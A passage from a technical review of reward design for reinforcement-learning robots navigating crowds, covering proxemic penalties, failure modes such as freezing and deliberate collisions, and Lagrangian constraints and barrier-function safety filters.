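| AttnGraph | distance | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 11.24 | 0.53 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 15.53 | 0.34 |
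| AttnGraph | relative velocity | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 11.73 | 0.55 | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 15.16 | 0.35 |
| AttnGraph | change in proxemic cost | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 12.56 | 0.65 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 16.23 | 0.67 |
| MultiSoc | none | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 10.90 | 0.48 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 14.59 | 0.19 |
| MultiSoc | distance | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 11.40 | 0.46 | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 14.77 | 0.35 |
| MultiSoc | relative velocity | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 11.42 | 0.55 | 0.77 ± 0.02 | 16.57 | 0.61 |
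| MultiSoc | change in proxemic cost | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 11.85 | 0.58 | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 16.20 | 0.71 |

The proxemic reward gave the largest minimum distance in all four comparisons. With AttnGraph in the circle, this distance rose from 0.48 to 0.65 m, far more than the spread of 0.02 m between training runs. Average time to collision rose from 1.83 to 2.38 s. The robot also moved more smoothly, but its path became 7% longer and its journey 4% slower. Success rose only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.87.

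The longer paths fit the calculation above. Soualhi and colleagues' plots show that robots trained with the proxemic reward took wide arcs around the edge of the crowd, while those trained with the other rewards passed through the middle more often. A robot penalized for crowding within 5 m can reduce its penalty by going around. This also raises the minimum distance, even though the reward hardly changes over the last half metre.

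In the corridor, MultiSoc's minimum distance to people, averaged over episodes, rose from 0.19 to 0.71 m, but the share of time it spent within 0.25 m of someone fell only from 5.1% to 4.2%. Most episodes probably improved a great deal while a few still included long spells at close range, which the average minimum distance can hide.

The team computed the social measures only over successful episodes, which can make a policy that fails in the hardest scenes look better than it is. This matters less for the proxemic reward, which matched or exceeded every other reward's success rate in each comparison. It matters more for AttnGraph with the relative-velocity reward, which failed in 41% of corridor episodes.

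In the corridor, that reward cut AttnGraph's success rate from 0.72 to 0.59 and raised its collision rate from 0.27 to 0.37. With MultiSoc in the same corridor, it raised the success rate from 0.60 to 0.77 and halved the collision rate from 0.38 to 0.19. Both changes are much larger than the variation between training runs. Soualhi and colleagues do not explain why the reward had opposite effects on the two networks. The robot's input may have played a part, since the reward depended on velocities that each network had to infer from successive positions. Testing only one network would have led to a confident but misleading conclusion about the reward. Maddumage and colleagues' own experiments had already shown that the benefit varied between networks.

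The study does not show whether rewarding changes in risk works better than penalizing risk itself, because the proxemic reward also differs from the others in the shape of its cost function, its reach and its averaging over people. No version penalized the robot by 0.15C at each step. By the derivation above, such a version would have the same best policy as the proxemic reward, apart from the effect of the end charge, so comparing the two would have shown how much using differences helps learning.

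### Changing the weight

Soualhi and colleagues also varied λ in the circle crossing. With both networks, as λ rose, the robot kept larger minimum distances, had longer times to collision and spent less time within 0.45 m of people. When λ became too large, the success rate fell because the robot avoided narrow gaps it could have used.

The derivation predicts this result for a term that contains a real penalty. A true potential-based term would leave the best policy unchanged at any weight, so increasing λ would give a fully trained robot no incentive to keep a larger distance. The sweep cannot rule out that λ also affected how well each robot learned, but a shift in the best policy is the simpler explanation because the distance changed steadily.

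The team also varied the robot's field of view. A wider and longer view generally raised success, which they attribute to earlier warning of conflicts. But the program counts only people in view when it computes C, and it widens the average as the sensor range grows, so these tests changed the reward along with the robot's input. With a narrow view, C also falls when somebody drops out of sight, so a robot that could turn its sensor away from people would earn reward without moving any further from them.

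### Why direction-blind fields did better

People generally need more room in front of them than behind, and many hand-designed planners use cost fields that stretch in the direction of walking. Soualhi and colleagues tried a directional field in the same reward and compared it with the round field in the circle crossing.

| Network | Field | Success | Path (m) | Minimum distance (m) | Time within 0.45 m | Share of that time in front of people |
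|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph | directional | 0.85 | 11.82 | 0.57 | 11.7% | 52% |
| AttnGraph | round | 0.87 | 12.56 | 0.65 | 6.6% | 51% |
| MultiSoc | directional | 0.90 | 11.23 | 0.51 | 13.8% | 48% |
| MultiSoc | round | 0.89 | 11.85 | 0.58 | 9.2% | 48% |

The round field kept the robot further from people and cut the time it spent within 0.45 m of them by at least a third. The directional field gave shorter paths and about the same success rate. With either field, the robot intruded in front of people about as often as behind them, so the directional field did not have the effect designers want.

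Soualhi and colleagues think the directional field is harder to learn from. When a person turns, the long side of their field turns too, and the penalty changes abruptly even if neither the person nor the robot has moved much. A round field changes only with distance, so similar scenes give similar rewards. This explanation is plausible, but averaging over 5 m should smooth out much of the jump.

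The robot's lack of velocity data could also explain the result. A round field depends only on positions, which the robot observes, but a directional field also depends on which way people are heading, which it does not observe directly. Under a directional field, two scenes that look identical to the robot at a given moment can therefore bring different penalties. Repeating the comparison with a robot that receives people's velocities would show whether the directional field itself is at fault. Without that test, the result is a good reason to prefer round fields for robots that observe only positions, but a weaker reason for robots that also track motion.

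## Behaviours that a badly chosen penalty produces

When Soualhi and colleagues set the weight of their crowding term too high, the robot succeeded less often because it avoided gaps it could have used. An even higher weight could keep a robot from setting off. Other mistakes in the reward lead robots to learn to collide, circle, push through people or pass them at exactly the distance where the penalty stops. Most of these behaviours earn the highest return available, so longer training will not remove them.

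### Freezing and wide detours

Under SARL's reward, a robot that stands still with nobody near has a return of zero. A detour that avoids everyone and reaches the goal in time has a positive return, even if it takes 20 s (0.9²⁰ = 0.12). Freezing is the best policy only when the penalties on every available route add up to more than the discounted goal reward. An excessive separation penalty therefore tends to cause wide detours, then freezing once the crowd is too dense for them.

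Suppose the goal is 8 s away, so that reaching it is worth 0.43, and the only way forward starts with a stretch where the clearance is 0.1 m. Under the printed formula, the penalties add up to 0.41 over nine steps and 0.45 over ten. If the stretch lasts ten steps (2.5 s), the robot therefore gets a higher return by staying where it is. With the goal 15 s away, five steps are enough to make staying the better choice. The same reward function can thus freeze a robot at the start of a long trip but not near the end.

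Zhu and colleagues saw the milder effect while tuning Digit's reward. When they raised the discomfort penalty from 0.1 per walking step to larger values such as 0.6, Digit entered the zones less often but took longer to reach its goal. Digit earns 0.3 per metre of progress, so each step in a zone cancels the reward for a third of a metre at the lower penalty and for 2 m at the higher one. At the higher penalty, five steps in a zone, or 2 s of walking, would cancel everything Digit can earn on an 8 m crossing.

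Zhu and colleagues left out the detailed results for lack of space, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also average navigation time over successful trials only, so any trials in which Digit froze until time ran out would not have raised the average.

A charge for movement can freeze an agent even when nobody is near. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated walkers to save energy as people do. Their basic model gives the energy used per second, for each kilogram of body weight, as

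2.23 + 1.26v²,

where v is the speed in m/s. The most efficient walking speed is 1.33 m/s, which uses exactly twice as much energy per second as standing still. If the reward is simply the energy used with a minus sign, standing still can win in two ways:

- Early in training, a walker that moves but does not find its goal pays for both the time and the movement. It can reduce only the second cost, so it learns to slow down and stop.
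- After training, discounting can still make standing still the best policy, because walking costs more now and saves energy only after arrival. If the time limit is far off, walking at 1.33 m/s beats standing still only when the trip is shorter than the time in which discounting halves a reward. At 0.9 per second that is 6.6 s, or about 9 m.

To remedy this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues reward the walker for each metre it moves towards its goal. Any reward above 1.68 per metre makes walking at 1.33 m/s better than standing still. At 3.35 per metre, the total reward per second becomes −(1.49 − 1.12v)², which is zero at 1.33 m/s and negative at every other speed, so the discount no longer affects the best speed. A designer of a crowd robot can similarly compare the progress reward for a stretch of the route with the separation penalties the robot is likely to incur there.

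### Freezing with other causes

Robots also freeze for reasons unrelated to a reward function. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied planners that predict where people will walk and then search for a safe path. Once the surroundings become complex enough, such a planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause found that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty contributed much to the problem, even though the area where each person might be grows with every second of prediction until it fills the room.

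In a dense crowd there may be no gap until people make one for the robot, and a planner that predicts each person separately cannot anticipate this cooperation. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015) argue in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing if it does anticipate it, and they developed a prediction model in which people and robot avoid each other jointly. Lowering a penalty would not enable a planner to predict that people will make room.

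Learned policies can also hesitate because they lack information. Sathyamoorthy, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured freezing in *DenseCAvoid*. With an obstacle 1 to 1.5 m away, a policy that used only a depth camera froze in 53% of trials. The rate was 33% for a policy that also had a laser scanner, and 5% for one that had both sensors and predictions of people's movements. When the obstacle was closer than 1 m, all three froze every time.

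In one of Chen and colleagues' test crossings, the LSTM-RL robot slowed down sharply between the fourth and eighth seconds to avoid the crowd, although the team had switched off the separation penalty. When Digit's policy received only the current laser map instead of the last nine, its average time rose from 28.8 s to 33.2 s and its steps inside discomfort zones rose from 226 to 546. Excessive caution about distance would also have lengthened the trips, but it would have reduced the intrusions.

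Training can also cause failures. *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) reports that SARL had a success rate of only 4% when trained among 20 people from the start, but 70% when trained among 10 people for the first half of training and 20 for the rest.

A designer can test whether the reward causes freezing by taking a scene in which the robot freezes, steering the robot through it by hand or with a planner, and adding up the rewards. If crossing gives a lower return than standing still, the reward needs changing. If it gives a higher return, the designer should first check the robot's inputs and training.

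### Colliding to end the penalties

A robot hemmed in by people can get a higher return by colliding, because a collision ends the separation penalties. The incentive is strongest when the robot almost touches someone, since the printed formula then gives a penalty of nearly 0.1 for each step of waiting. If the robot could reach its goal in 8 s, including the wait, the collision penalty and the lost goal reward would total 0.68. With discounting, the penalties for waiting total 0.65 after seven steps and 0.73 after eight (2 s), so colliding at once gives the higher return if the robot would otherwise be stuck for 2 s or more.

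The coded formula gives a quarter of the penalty, which removes the problem in this scene. Even if the robot spent all 8 s just short of contact, it would lose only 0.55.

Zhu and colleagues' larger discomfort penalty also makes this problem worse. When Digit is 4 m from its goal, it can still earn a reward of 1.7 before discounting. If it collides, it loses that reward and receives a penalty of 0.6, for a total loss of 2.3. At 0.1 per step, Digit would have to spend 23 steps in a discomfort zone, about 9 s, to lose as much. At 0.6 per step, four steps, or 1.6 s, would be enough. Raising the discomfort penalty without raising the collision penalty therefore encourages both freezing and deliberate collisions.

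These calculations point to a risk but do not prove that trained robots behave this way. SARL's robot spent only about 0.2 s per crossing inside the discomfort zone, so it rarely had anything to gain from a collision. The risk is greater in packed crowds, where a robot can be stuck near people for several seconds.

The simplest fix is to make the collision penalty larger than the most the robot could be penalised for waiting, which is 3.85 for SARL (see the earlier section on weights). Another is to let the episode continue after contact, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* does, so that hitting someone does not stop the other penalties. A designer could also cap the total separation penalty per episode, but a robot that reached the cap would then have no reason to keep its distance.

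### Circling and hovering for progress rewards

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, gave the classic example of a reward loop, in which a bicycle agent rode in circles because it was not penalised for riding away from its goal. Ng and colleagues traced well-known faults of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based.

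Anas and colleagues use a progress reward with the same weakness. Their robot earns 1 point for every step that brings it closer to its goal and 1 point for every step that turns it more directly towards the goal, but loses nothing for moving or turning away. By rocking back and forth, it could earn each point on every other step, an average of 1 point per step. At 0.15 s per step, 30 s of rocking would earn 200 points, as much as reaching the goal.

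The team therefore subtracts 2 points at every step, explicitly to stop the robot from oscillating around its goal. Apart from the one-off rewards, the robot can then earn at most zero points per step, and it loses an average of 1 point per step when it oscillates.

This step cost also applies while the robot waits. Without discounting, a 30 s wait loses the robot 400 points, which equals the collision penalty of 200 plus the goal reward of 200. A step cost that prevents loops can therefore create an incentive to collide, although the robot never collided in its 40 simulated test runs.

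Penalising lost progress is a safer remedy. H2INT's progress term adds 4 points for each metre gained and subtracts 4 for each metre lost, so a robot that moves 0.25 m towards the goal and then back gains 1 point and loses it a step later. Discounting makes the loss slightly smaller than the gain, but rocking back and forth forever would still add only about 0.5 to the return, compared with 10 for reaching the goal.

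However, H2INT applies the progress term only outside the discomfort zone, and this leaves a loophole. Imagine someone standing still just behind the robot:

1. The robot moves 0.25 m towards its goal, which takes it out of the person's discomfort zone, and gains 1 point.
2. It moves back to a clearance of 0.24 m. Because it is now inside the zone, it receives a separation penalty of 0.1 instead of losing 1 point for moving away from its goal.
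3. It repeats both moves and gains nearly 0.9 each time.

Twelve repetitions take 6 s and earn as much as the goal reward, before discounting. People rarely stand still for that long in a simulated crossing, but they do in a lobby. Applying the progress term at every step, both inside and outside the zone, closes the loophole.

### Pushing through people who always give way

If simulated people reliably step aside, a robot can drive straight at them without incurring a penalty. Suppose a robot and a person are on a collision course, and going around would delay the robot by half a second. With the goal 8 s away, this delay lowers the return by 0.022. Going straight on does not lower the return if the person moves aside and leaves a gap of 0.2 m, but lowers it by 0.68 if they collide. Going straight on therefore has the higher return unless more than about 3% of people fail to move. The reward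 does not include the time the other person loses.

One fix is to train the robot among people who do not react to it. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) does this with 20 people in a 12 m square, and states that it prevents the robot from exploiting people's cooperation by driving aggressively.

This repair conflicts with Trautman and colleagues' remedy for freezing. A robot that has never met a cooperative person cannot learn that a gap may open when it approaches, so it may wait or make detours where a person would walk on. A reasonable compromise is a crowd in which only some people react to the robot. In Shen and colleagues' simulations, each person notices the robot with a certain probability. Zhu and colleagues let people react to Digit only when they are walking faster than it. Since these people prefer to walk at 1 m/s and Digit can walk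 at no more than 0.4 m/s, most of them probably react.

### L2B: paying to clear a path

Nishimura and Yonetani's method, L2B, short for "Learning to Balance", lets the robot ask for room. It can beep, and the simulated people within 1 m in front of it then move away. They treat the choice between beeping and going around as a social dilemma, in which each side is tempted to exploit the other although both would do better by cooperating. The whole crowd counts as one player, and cooperating means giving way. There are four outcomes:

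- If both give way, everyone travels fairly safely and quickly.
- If only the robot gives way, it travels slowly.
- If only the crowd gives way, the robot gets ahead fastest, which is the temptation.
- If neither gives way, the flow of people breaks down and collisions become likely.

Frequent beeping can lead from the third outcome to the fourth, because people in a packed crowd have nowhere to go. The reward is meant to discourage both constant beeping and constant yielding. Its collision penalty is SARL's 0.25, and its goal reward falls from 1 to 0.9 over the time allowed. If d is the distance to the nearest person in metres, the robot also receives

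- 0.2 × (d − 1) if it beeps and d is below 1 m;
- 0.5 × (d − 0.2) if the first case does not apply and d is below 0.2 m.

The paper measures distances between centres, but two bodies would touch before their centres were 0.2 m apart, so d is more likely to be the clearance between them. If so, the second line is exactly SARL's separation penalty, which punishes the robot for being close and not for giving way. Giving way lowers the robot's return only by delaying its arrival, because the goal reward is discounted and shrinks over time.

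Nishimura and Yonetani chose the coefficients 0.5 and 0.2 so that getting too close would carry a larger penalty than clearing a path. The formula does not do this, because the penalty for beeping starts at a much greater distance. At 0.1 m, the penalty is 0.18 for beeping and 0.05 for staying silent. At 0.9 m, the penalty for beeping is only 0.02, so the reward mainly encourages the robot to beep early, which may be a good thing.

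The team tested L2B, built on SARL's network, against SARL without a beep. Both robots could only stand still or move at full speed in one of eight directions. Each row of the table covers 500 circle crossings.

| People | Method | Success | Collision | Timeout | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | L2B | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 10.14 |
| 5 | SARL | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 10.09 |
| 10 | L2B | 90.4% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 11.31 |
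| 10 | SARL | 92.2% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 11.91 |
| 15 | L2B | 88.0% | 11.8% | 0.2% | 11.60 |
| 15 | SARL | 77.8% | 6.4% | 15.8% | 12.43 |
| 20 | L2B | 90.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 13.85 |
| 20 | SARL | 70.0% | 18.4% | 11.6% | 13.50 |

L2B almost eliminated timeouts, but it collided nearly twice as often as SARL in crowds of 10 and 15 people. With 15 people, timeouts fell by 15.6 percentage points, while successes rose by 10.2 and collisions by 5.4. Extra collisions offset about a third of the improvement in timeouts. Nishimura and Yonetani consider this a small drawback, but it is hard to accept for a robot among real people.

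The comparison also gives L2B an ability that SARL lacks, so it does not test the reward. Their experiment varying the weight on beeping from 0.1 to 0.4 is a better test. Lowering the penalty for beeping raised the success rate with 15 people but reduced it with 20. In one example with 20 people, the robot beeped repeatedly at people who had no room to move and then collided. This supports their view that the right amount of beeping depends on the crowd, though they did not report results for a robot with no beeping penalty.

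Nishimura and Yonetani acknowledge that their simulated people follow a fixed rule and cannot refuse to move, learn to ignore the beep, or beep back. The robot may therefore learn to depend on a response that real people will not always give. Later work has used the distance term without the beep. In Soualhi and colleagues' 2026 comparison, this term gave a higher success rate than no social term in only one of four settings.

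### Skimming the edge of the penalty zone

A penalty that cuts off at the discomfort distance teaches agents to pass people at exactly that distance, as CADRL's agents did. This is harmless if people find the distance comfortable and the robot can measure it exactly, but neither condition is certain to hold.

Suppose errors in position change the actual clearance by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. A robot that aims for a clearance of 0.2 m will touch the person in about 2.3% of passes. Over five such passes, it has an 11% chance of hitting at least one person. Aiming for 0.3 m cuts this chance to 0.7%.

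Training with the same errors gives the robot a reason to leave a margin. If it aims for 0.2 m, it will sometimes end up inside the zone, and the average penalty under SARL's printed formula will be 0.020 per step. If it aims for 0.3 m, the average falls to 0.004. Over a pass of four steps, the extra 0.1 m reduces the total penalty by about 0.06, while the slightly longer path lowers the reward by only about 0.002. With exact positions, the penalty would be zero at either distance.

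A designer who cannot simulate the errors can instead widen the zone to the distance the agent should keep from people, plus an allowance for error. Removing the cut-off from the curve also works, but it produces the long tails described earlier.

### Metrics that expose or hide each behaviour

| Behaviour | Metric that exposes it | Metric that can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | timeout rate; time spent almost stationary | collision rate; navigation time over successes only |
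| Colliding to end penalties | share of collisions that follow a long spell in the discomfort zone | average return; discomfort time per episode |
| Circling or hovering | path length over all episodes, including timeouts | average return; share of time in discomfort |
| Pushing through | success among people who ignore the robot; extra travel time for people | success and navigation time among people who give way |
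| Skimming the edge | the spread of closest distances, one per pass | discomfort frequency with the same limit as the reward |

Path length can reveal circling but not pausing, because a robot adds no distance while standing still. Average return is a poor check on most of these behaviours because the behaviours increase it.

Measures based on a share of time favour robots that take longer. Anas and colleagues noticed this in their social score, which is 100 minus the percentage of steps in which the robot is on course for an imminent collision. Ten such steps in a crossing of 100 steps give a score of 90. If the robot then wanders through empty space for another 300 steps, its score rises to 97.5, although its behaviour around people has not changed. They suggest counting only the steps in which an obstacle is within the robot's detection range. SARL's discomfort frequency has the same weakness.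 One second too close to someone is 10% of a 10 s crossing but only 5% of a 20 s detour. Reporting the number of seconds as well would prevent a slow robot from looking more considerate than it is.

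## Using constraints and safety filters instead of a fixed penalty

Suppose a hospital will accept a delivery robot that spends, on average, at most one second per crossing within 0.45 m of somebody. The designer cannot express this requirement with a separation penalty, which only sets how much reward the robot loses per second. The time the robot then spends close to people depends on the crowd, the goal reward and the discount factor. If the penalty turns out to be too low, the designer has to raise it, retrain the robot and measure again.

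Constrained reinforcement learning automates the search for a penalty weight. The designer keeps the task reward, records closeness to people as a separate cost, and sets a limit on that cost. A safety filter instead checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces any action that would break a safety rule.

### From a limit to a penalty weight

For a given policy, let J_R be the average task return per episode and J_C the average total cost. The designer chooses a budget B and wants the policy with the highest J_R among those with J_C ≤ B. The Lagrangian method turns this into a series of ordinary training problems:

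1. Combine the two aims in one expression, L = J_R − λ × (J_C − B), where λ is a number that cannot be negative, called the multiplier.
2. For each policy, take the λ that makes L smallest. If the policy is within budget, that is λ = 0, and L equals J_R. If the policy is over budget, L falls without limit as λ grows. The policy with the highest L under this rule is therefore the best one within budget.
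3. Hold λ fixed. The term λB is then the same for every policy, so maximising L means maximising J_R − λJ_C. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ times the cost at every step.
4. Hold the policy fixed. Raising λ by one unit changes L by −(J_C − B). To make L smaller, the program raises λ when the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − B)),

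where η sets the size of the adjustment. Training alternates between steps 3 and 4, so the multiplier is a penalty weight that the program adjusts as it goes.

In the hospital example, the cost is the number of seconds spent within 0.45 m of anyone, B is 1, η is 0.05, and λ starts at 0.10.

| Round | Average cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 s | 0.05 × 2.0 = +0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.8 s | 0.05 × 0.8 = +0.04 | 0.24 |
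| 3 | 0.6 s | 0.05 × (−0.4) = −0.02 | 0.22 |

A weight of 0.22 per second is 0.055 per step of 0.25 s, close to the penalty that SARL's printed formula gives at a clearance of 0.1 m. If the average cost settles at exactly 1 s, λ stops changing and the robot trains on a fixed penalty. The designer could have set that penalty at the start, but only by knowing the weight in advance. If the designer changes the goal reward or the discount factor, the program finds a new weight for the same limit.

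The crowd-navigation methods below use PPO-Lagrangian, which adds this update to PPO, a standard learning algorithm that restricts how far the policy can move in one round. Separate networks estimate future reward and future cost. From these, the program computes how much better than average an action was for reward (A_R) and how much worse for cost (A_C), and trains the policy on

(A_R − λA_C) ÷ (1 + λ).

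Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the training signal at a steady scale. The task reward has 82% of the weight when λ is 0.22 and 10% when λ is 9.

### What a limit on the average leaves open

The budget applies to an average, so an agent can meet the hospital's limit by spending one second near people in each of ten crossings, or ten seconds in one crossing and none in the other nine. The designer still has to choose the cost function, including its zone, its curve and how it combines the costs from several people, so most of the earlier questions about penalties remain.

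Training can swing back and forth around the limit. In Massiani and colleagues' example from the section on weights, the designer allows a 10% failure rate, but the best policy jumps from always failing to never failing at a single value of the penalty. A multiplier would rise past that value, fall back below it and rise again. The failure rate might average 10% over training, yet the final policy could be one that always fails.

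A limit can also be impossible to meet. If no policy in the hospital's crowd gets below 1.5 s, λ keeps rising by at least 0.025 every round, and the task reward loses its influence. If the robot can meet the limit only by staying out of the crowd, it learns to do that.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) notes that Lagrangian methods may have to break their constraints during training to learn a safe policy, which makes them unsuitable for training directly on a physical robot. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that constrained methods for crowds, including one that constrains a changing distance to people, generally give no explicit guarantee about the probability of staying safe.

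A constraint does not always beat a well-chosen penalty. Thomas and colleagues tested their method, which computes a fixed-form penalty from the range of rewards, on four simulated walking and running robots. They compared it with several other methods, including two that used Lagrangian constraints. The penalty method earned returns comparable to those of the Lagrangian methods, with far fewer safety violations during training. However, it also looked ahead using a learned model of the robot's motion, an advantage the Lagrangian methods lacked.

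### Limiting intrusions in a crowd

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies PPO-Lagrangian to a robot that shares a 12 m square with 20 people who ignore it. The constraint limits how far the robot intrudes into zones around people instead of limiting collisions, because collisions are too rare to guide training well.

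Each person has a zone that extends 0.25 m beyond contact, plus one around each of their next two predicted positions. The size of a predicted zone depends on how wrong recent predictions have been. If the latest error was larger than the current error bound, the bound grows by 0.9 times a learning rate, and otherwise it shrinks by 0.1 times that rate. With a rate of 0.05, these steps are 0.045 m and 0.005 m, so the bound settles at a level that about one error in ten exceeds. The program runs three such estimators at different rates and favours those that have done best. In tests, the bounds covered 90% to 92% of the errors.

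The cost at each step is 2.5 times the depth, in metres, of the deepest intrusion. The reward keeps Liu and colleagues' values for the goal, collisions and progress. The constrained policy collided in 2.9% of episodes, compared with 5.9% for an unconstrained policy with the same network and uncertainty estimates. It also spent less time in people's actual future paths (2.7% compared with 8.8%), but its average navigation time was longer (17.5 s compared with 13.4 s). These differences are much larger than the variation among the three training runs of each version. The paper does not make clear whether the unconstrained policy was penalised for intrusions at a fixed weight, so the differences may reflect the cost function as much as the constraint.

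The team also trained policies with different limits, using one training seed and 1,250 test episodes for each.

| Cost limit | Success | Collision | Time in future paths | Navigation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 96.96% | 2.80% | 2.73% | 18.5 s |
| 0.6 | 96.72% | 3.04% | 3.59% | 16.2 s |
| 0.8 | 94.56% | 5.44% | 5.61% | 13.6 s |
| 1.0 | 94.32% | 5.68% | 6.62% | 13.5 s |
| 1.2 | 93.76% | 6.24% | 7.31% | 13.0 s |

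Raising the limit consistently made the robot faster and more intrusive, which is the predictable response a designer wants. Going from 0.4 to 0.6 saved over 2 s with almost no increase in collisions, whereas going from 0.6 to 0.8 saved about as much again but raised the collision rate by 2.4 points. Yao and colleagues recommend the lowest limit at which training still converges, but the results in this table are a good reason to choose 0.6.

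The limits are hard to interpret. A cost limit of 0.4 allows 0.16 m of intrusion depth in total over a crossing, such as two steps at 0.08 m each. Few hospitals would state a requirement in that form, so a designer still needs a table like this one to connect the limit to something people care about.

A policy that learns to stay within a limit in one crowd may not do so in another. When a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s, the constrained policy's time in people's future paths rose from 2.7% to 6.8%, and its collision rate rose to 12.8%, compared with 23.0% for the unconstrained policy. Yao and colleagues also trained the constrained method among people who avoided the robot. The resulting policy collided in 0.9% of episodes in that crowd and in 49.5% among people who ignored the robot.

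### Changing limits compared with changing weights

*Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of tuning on a robot that has to follow one person among 39 others. The robot's reward depends only on success, collision and losing the person, who counts as lost when more than 5 m away. Three separate costs measure following distance beyond 1 m, intrusions into other people's zones, and clearance below 0.5 m from obstacles. Each cost has its own limit and multiplier.

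The cost for following has a target value instead of an upper limit because a robot can also follow too closely. The cost's multiplier can therefore become negative, and training then rewards the robot for dropping back.

The team compared this method with a policy that used the same network and uncertainty estimates but combined all the costs into one reward with fixed weights. Under each aim in the table, the figures before the slash are for limits and those after it are for fixed weights.

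| Aim | Change to limits | Change to weights | Collisions with people | Person lost | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.6 for both | none | 10.7% / 12.9% | 5.8% / 8.1% | 2.35 m / 2.26 m |
| Safer | following 4.0, people 3.2 | people doubled | 8.8% / 12.8% | 10.1% / 7.7% | 2.54 m / 2.28 m |
| Closer | following 3.2, people 4.0 | following doubled | 14.2% / 15.4% | 3.2% / 8.7% | 2.23 m / 2.26 m |

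Changing the limits moved every measure in the intended direction. Doubling the weight on people's safety changed the collision rate by 0.08 percentage points, or one episode in 1,250, and doubling the weight on following did not bring the robot any closer.

This is useful evidence that limits make behavior easier to control than weights do, but the comparison was uneven. Each new pair of limits tightened one limit and loosened the other, while each new set of weights changed only one weight. The team also tried only one new value for each weight, double the original. By the derivation above, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier builds in the same trade-off, so the failure of the doubled weights is better evidence of how hard it is to find good weights than of what weights can achieve.

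### Weights that change with the scene

A multiplier changes between rounds of training, in response to results. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Adaptive Reward Optimization Method for Robot Navigation*, instead change the weight from moment to moment, using a fixed formula. They compute a risk score

C = sum over people in view of v × e^(−D²/(2σ²)),

where v is a person's speed, D their distance from the robot, and σ is 8 m. The collision penalty is 10C. Inside the danger zone, the robot also loses (C/2) × e^(1 − 0.1d) per step, where d is the distance to the nearest person. (The paper prints this term with a plus sign, but describes it as a penalty.)

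Because σ is larger than the robot's 5 m sensor range, someone at 5 m counts 83% as much as someone at 1 m. The score is therefore roughly the sum of everybody's speed. With five people in view walking at 1 m/s, the penalty is between 41 and 50 for a collision and about 6 for each step in the danger zone, compared with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. The exponential changes by only 3% between contact and 0.3 m, so it acts as a step function. If everyone in view is standing still, C is zero, and the robot gets no penalty for hitting one of them.

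He and colleagues trained with 20 people and tested with 10 to 30, with 500 episodes for each test. They compared their reward with Liu and colleagues' reward and Kim and colleagues' Gaussian reward.

| People | Success: Liu | Success: Kim | Success: adaptive | Time in future paths: Liu | Time in future paths: Kim | Time in future paths: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2.13% | 1.84% | 1.11% |
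| 20 | 93% | 95% | 97% | 4.67% | 4.36% | 2.94% |
| 25 | 84% | 86% | 95% | 5.54% | 5.12% | 3.51% |
| 30 | 75% | 73% | 82% | 7.26% | 7.55% | 6.74% |

The gains with 25 and 30 people are too large to be chance variation between test episodes, but He and colleagues used a single training seed. The adaptive penalties are also much larger on average than the fixed ones. No test used a fixed penalty of the same average size, so the benefit may come from the penalty's size rather than its adaptation.

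*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* instead uses a penalty that shrinks as more people come near, and it also reports better results in dense crowds. The two findings may be compatible because the crowds differ in density. He and colleagues' densest crowd has 0.21 people per square metre, which leaves room to go around, while the other method's densest crowd has 2.33.

### Correcting an action before the robot takes it

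A control barrier function is a number h that is zero or more whenever the state is safe. Wang and colleagues start from the standard version for avoiding a person,

h = D² − R²,

where D is the distance between centres and R the sum of the radii. The filter allows an action only if the rate of change of h is at least −k × h, for some positive constant k. The robot may approach quickly while h is large, but has to slow down as h shrinks, and at h = 0 it may not get any closer.

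Since h falls at 2D times the closing speed, the rule sets a speed limit:

closing speed ≤ k × (D² − R²) ÷ (2D).

With radii of 0.3 m each and k at 1 per second, the limit is 0.91 m/s at a clearance of 1.4 m, 0.32 m/s at 0.4 m and 0.09 m/s at 0.1 m. If the policy outputs a velocity that exceeds the limit, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the closest permitted velocity. For example, if someone is standing 0.4 m away and the policy outputs 0.5 m/s towards them and 0.87 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the forward part to 0.32 m/s and leaves the sideways part unchanged, so the robot moves past them.

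Yao and colleagues describe a barrier function as constraining a derivative and their own method as constraining an integral. A barrier function limits how fast safety may decline at each moment, while their method limits the total over an episode and so achieves only expected safety.

Filters can work very well when obstacles don't move. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy averaged between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions in four traffic scenarios, each run five times for 30 s. Adding a filter that kept the vehicle within the road boundaries eliminated the collisions.

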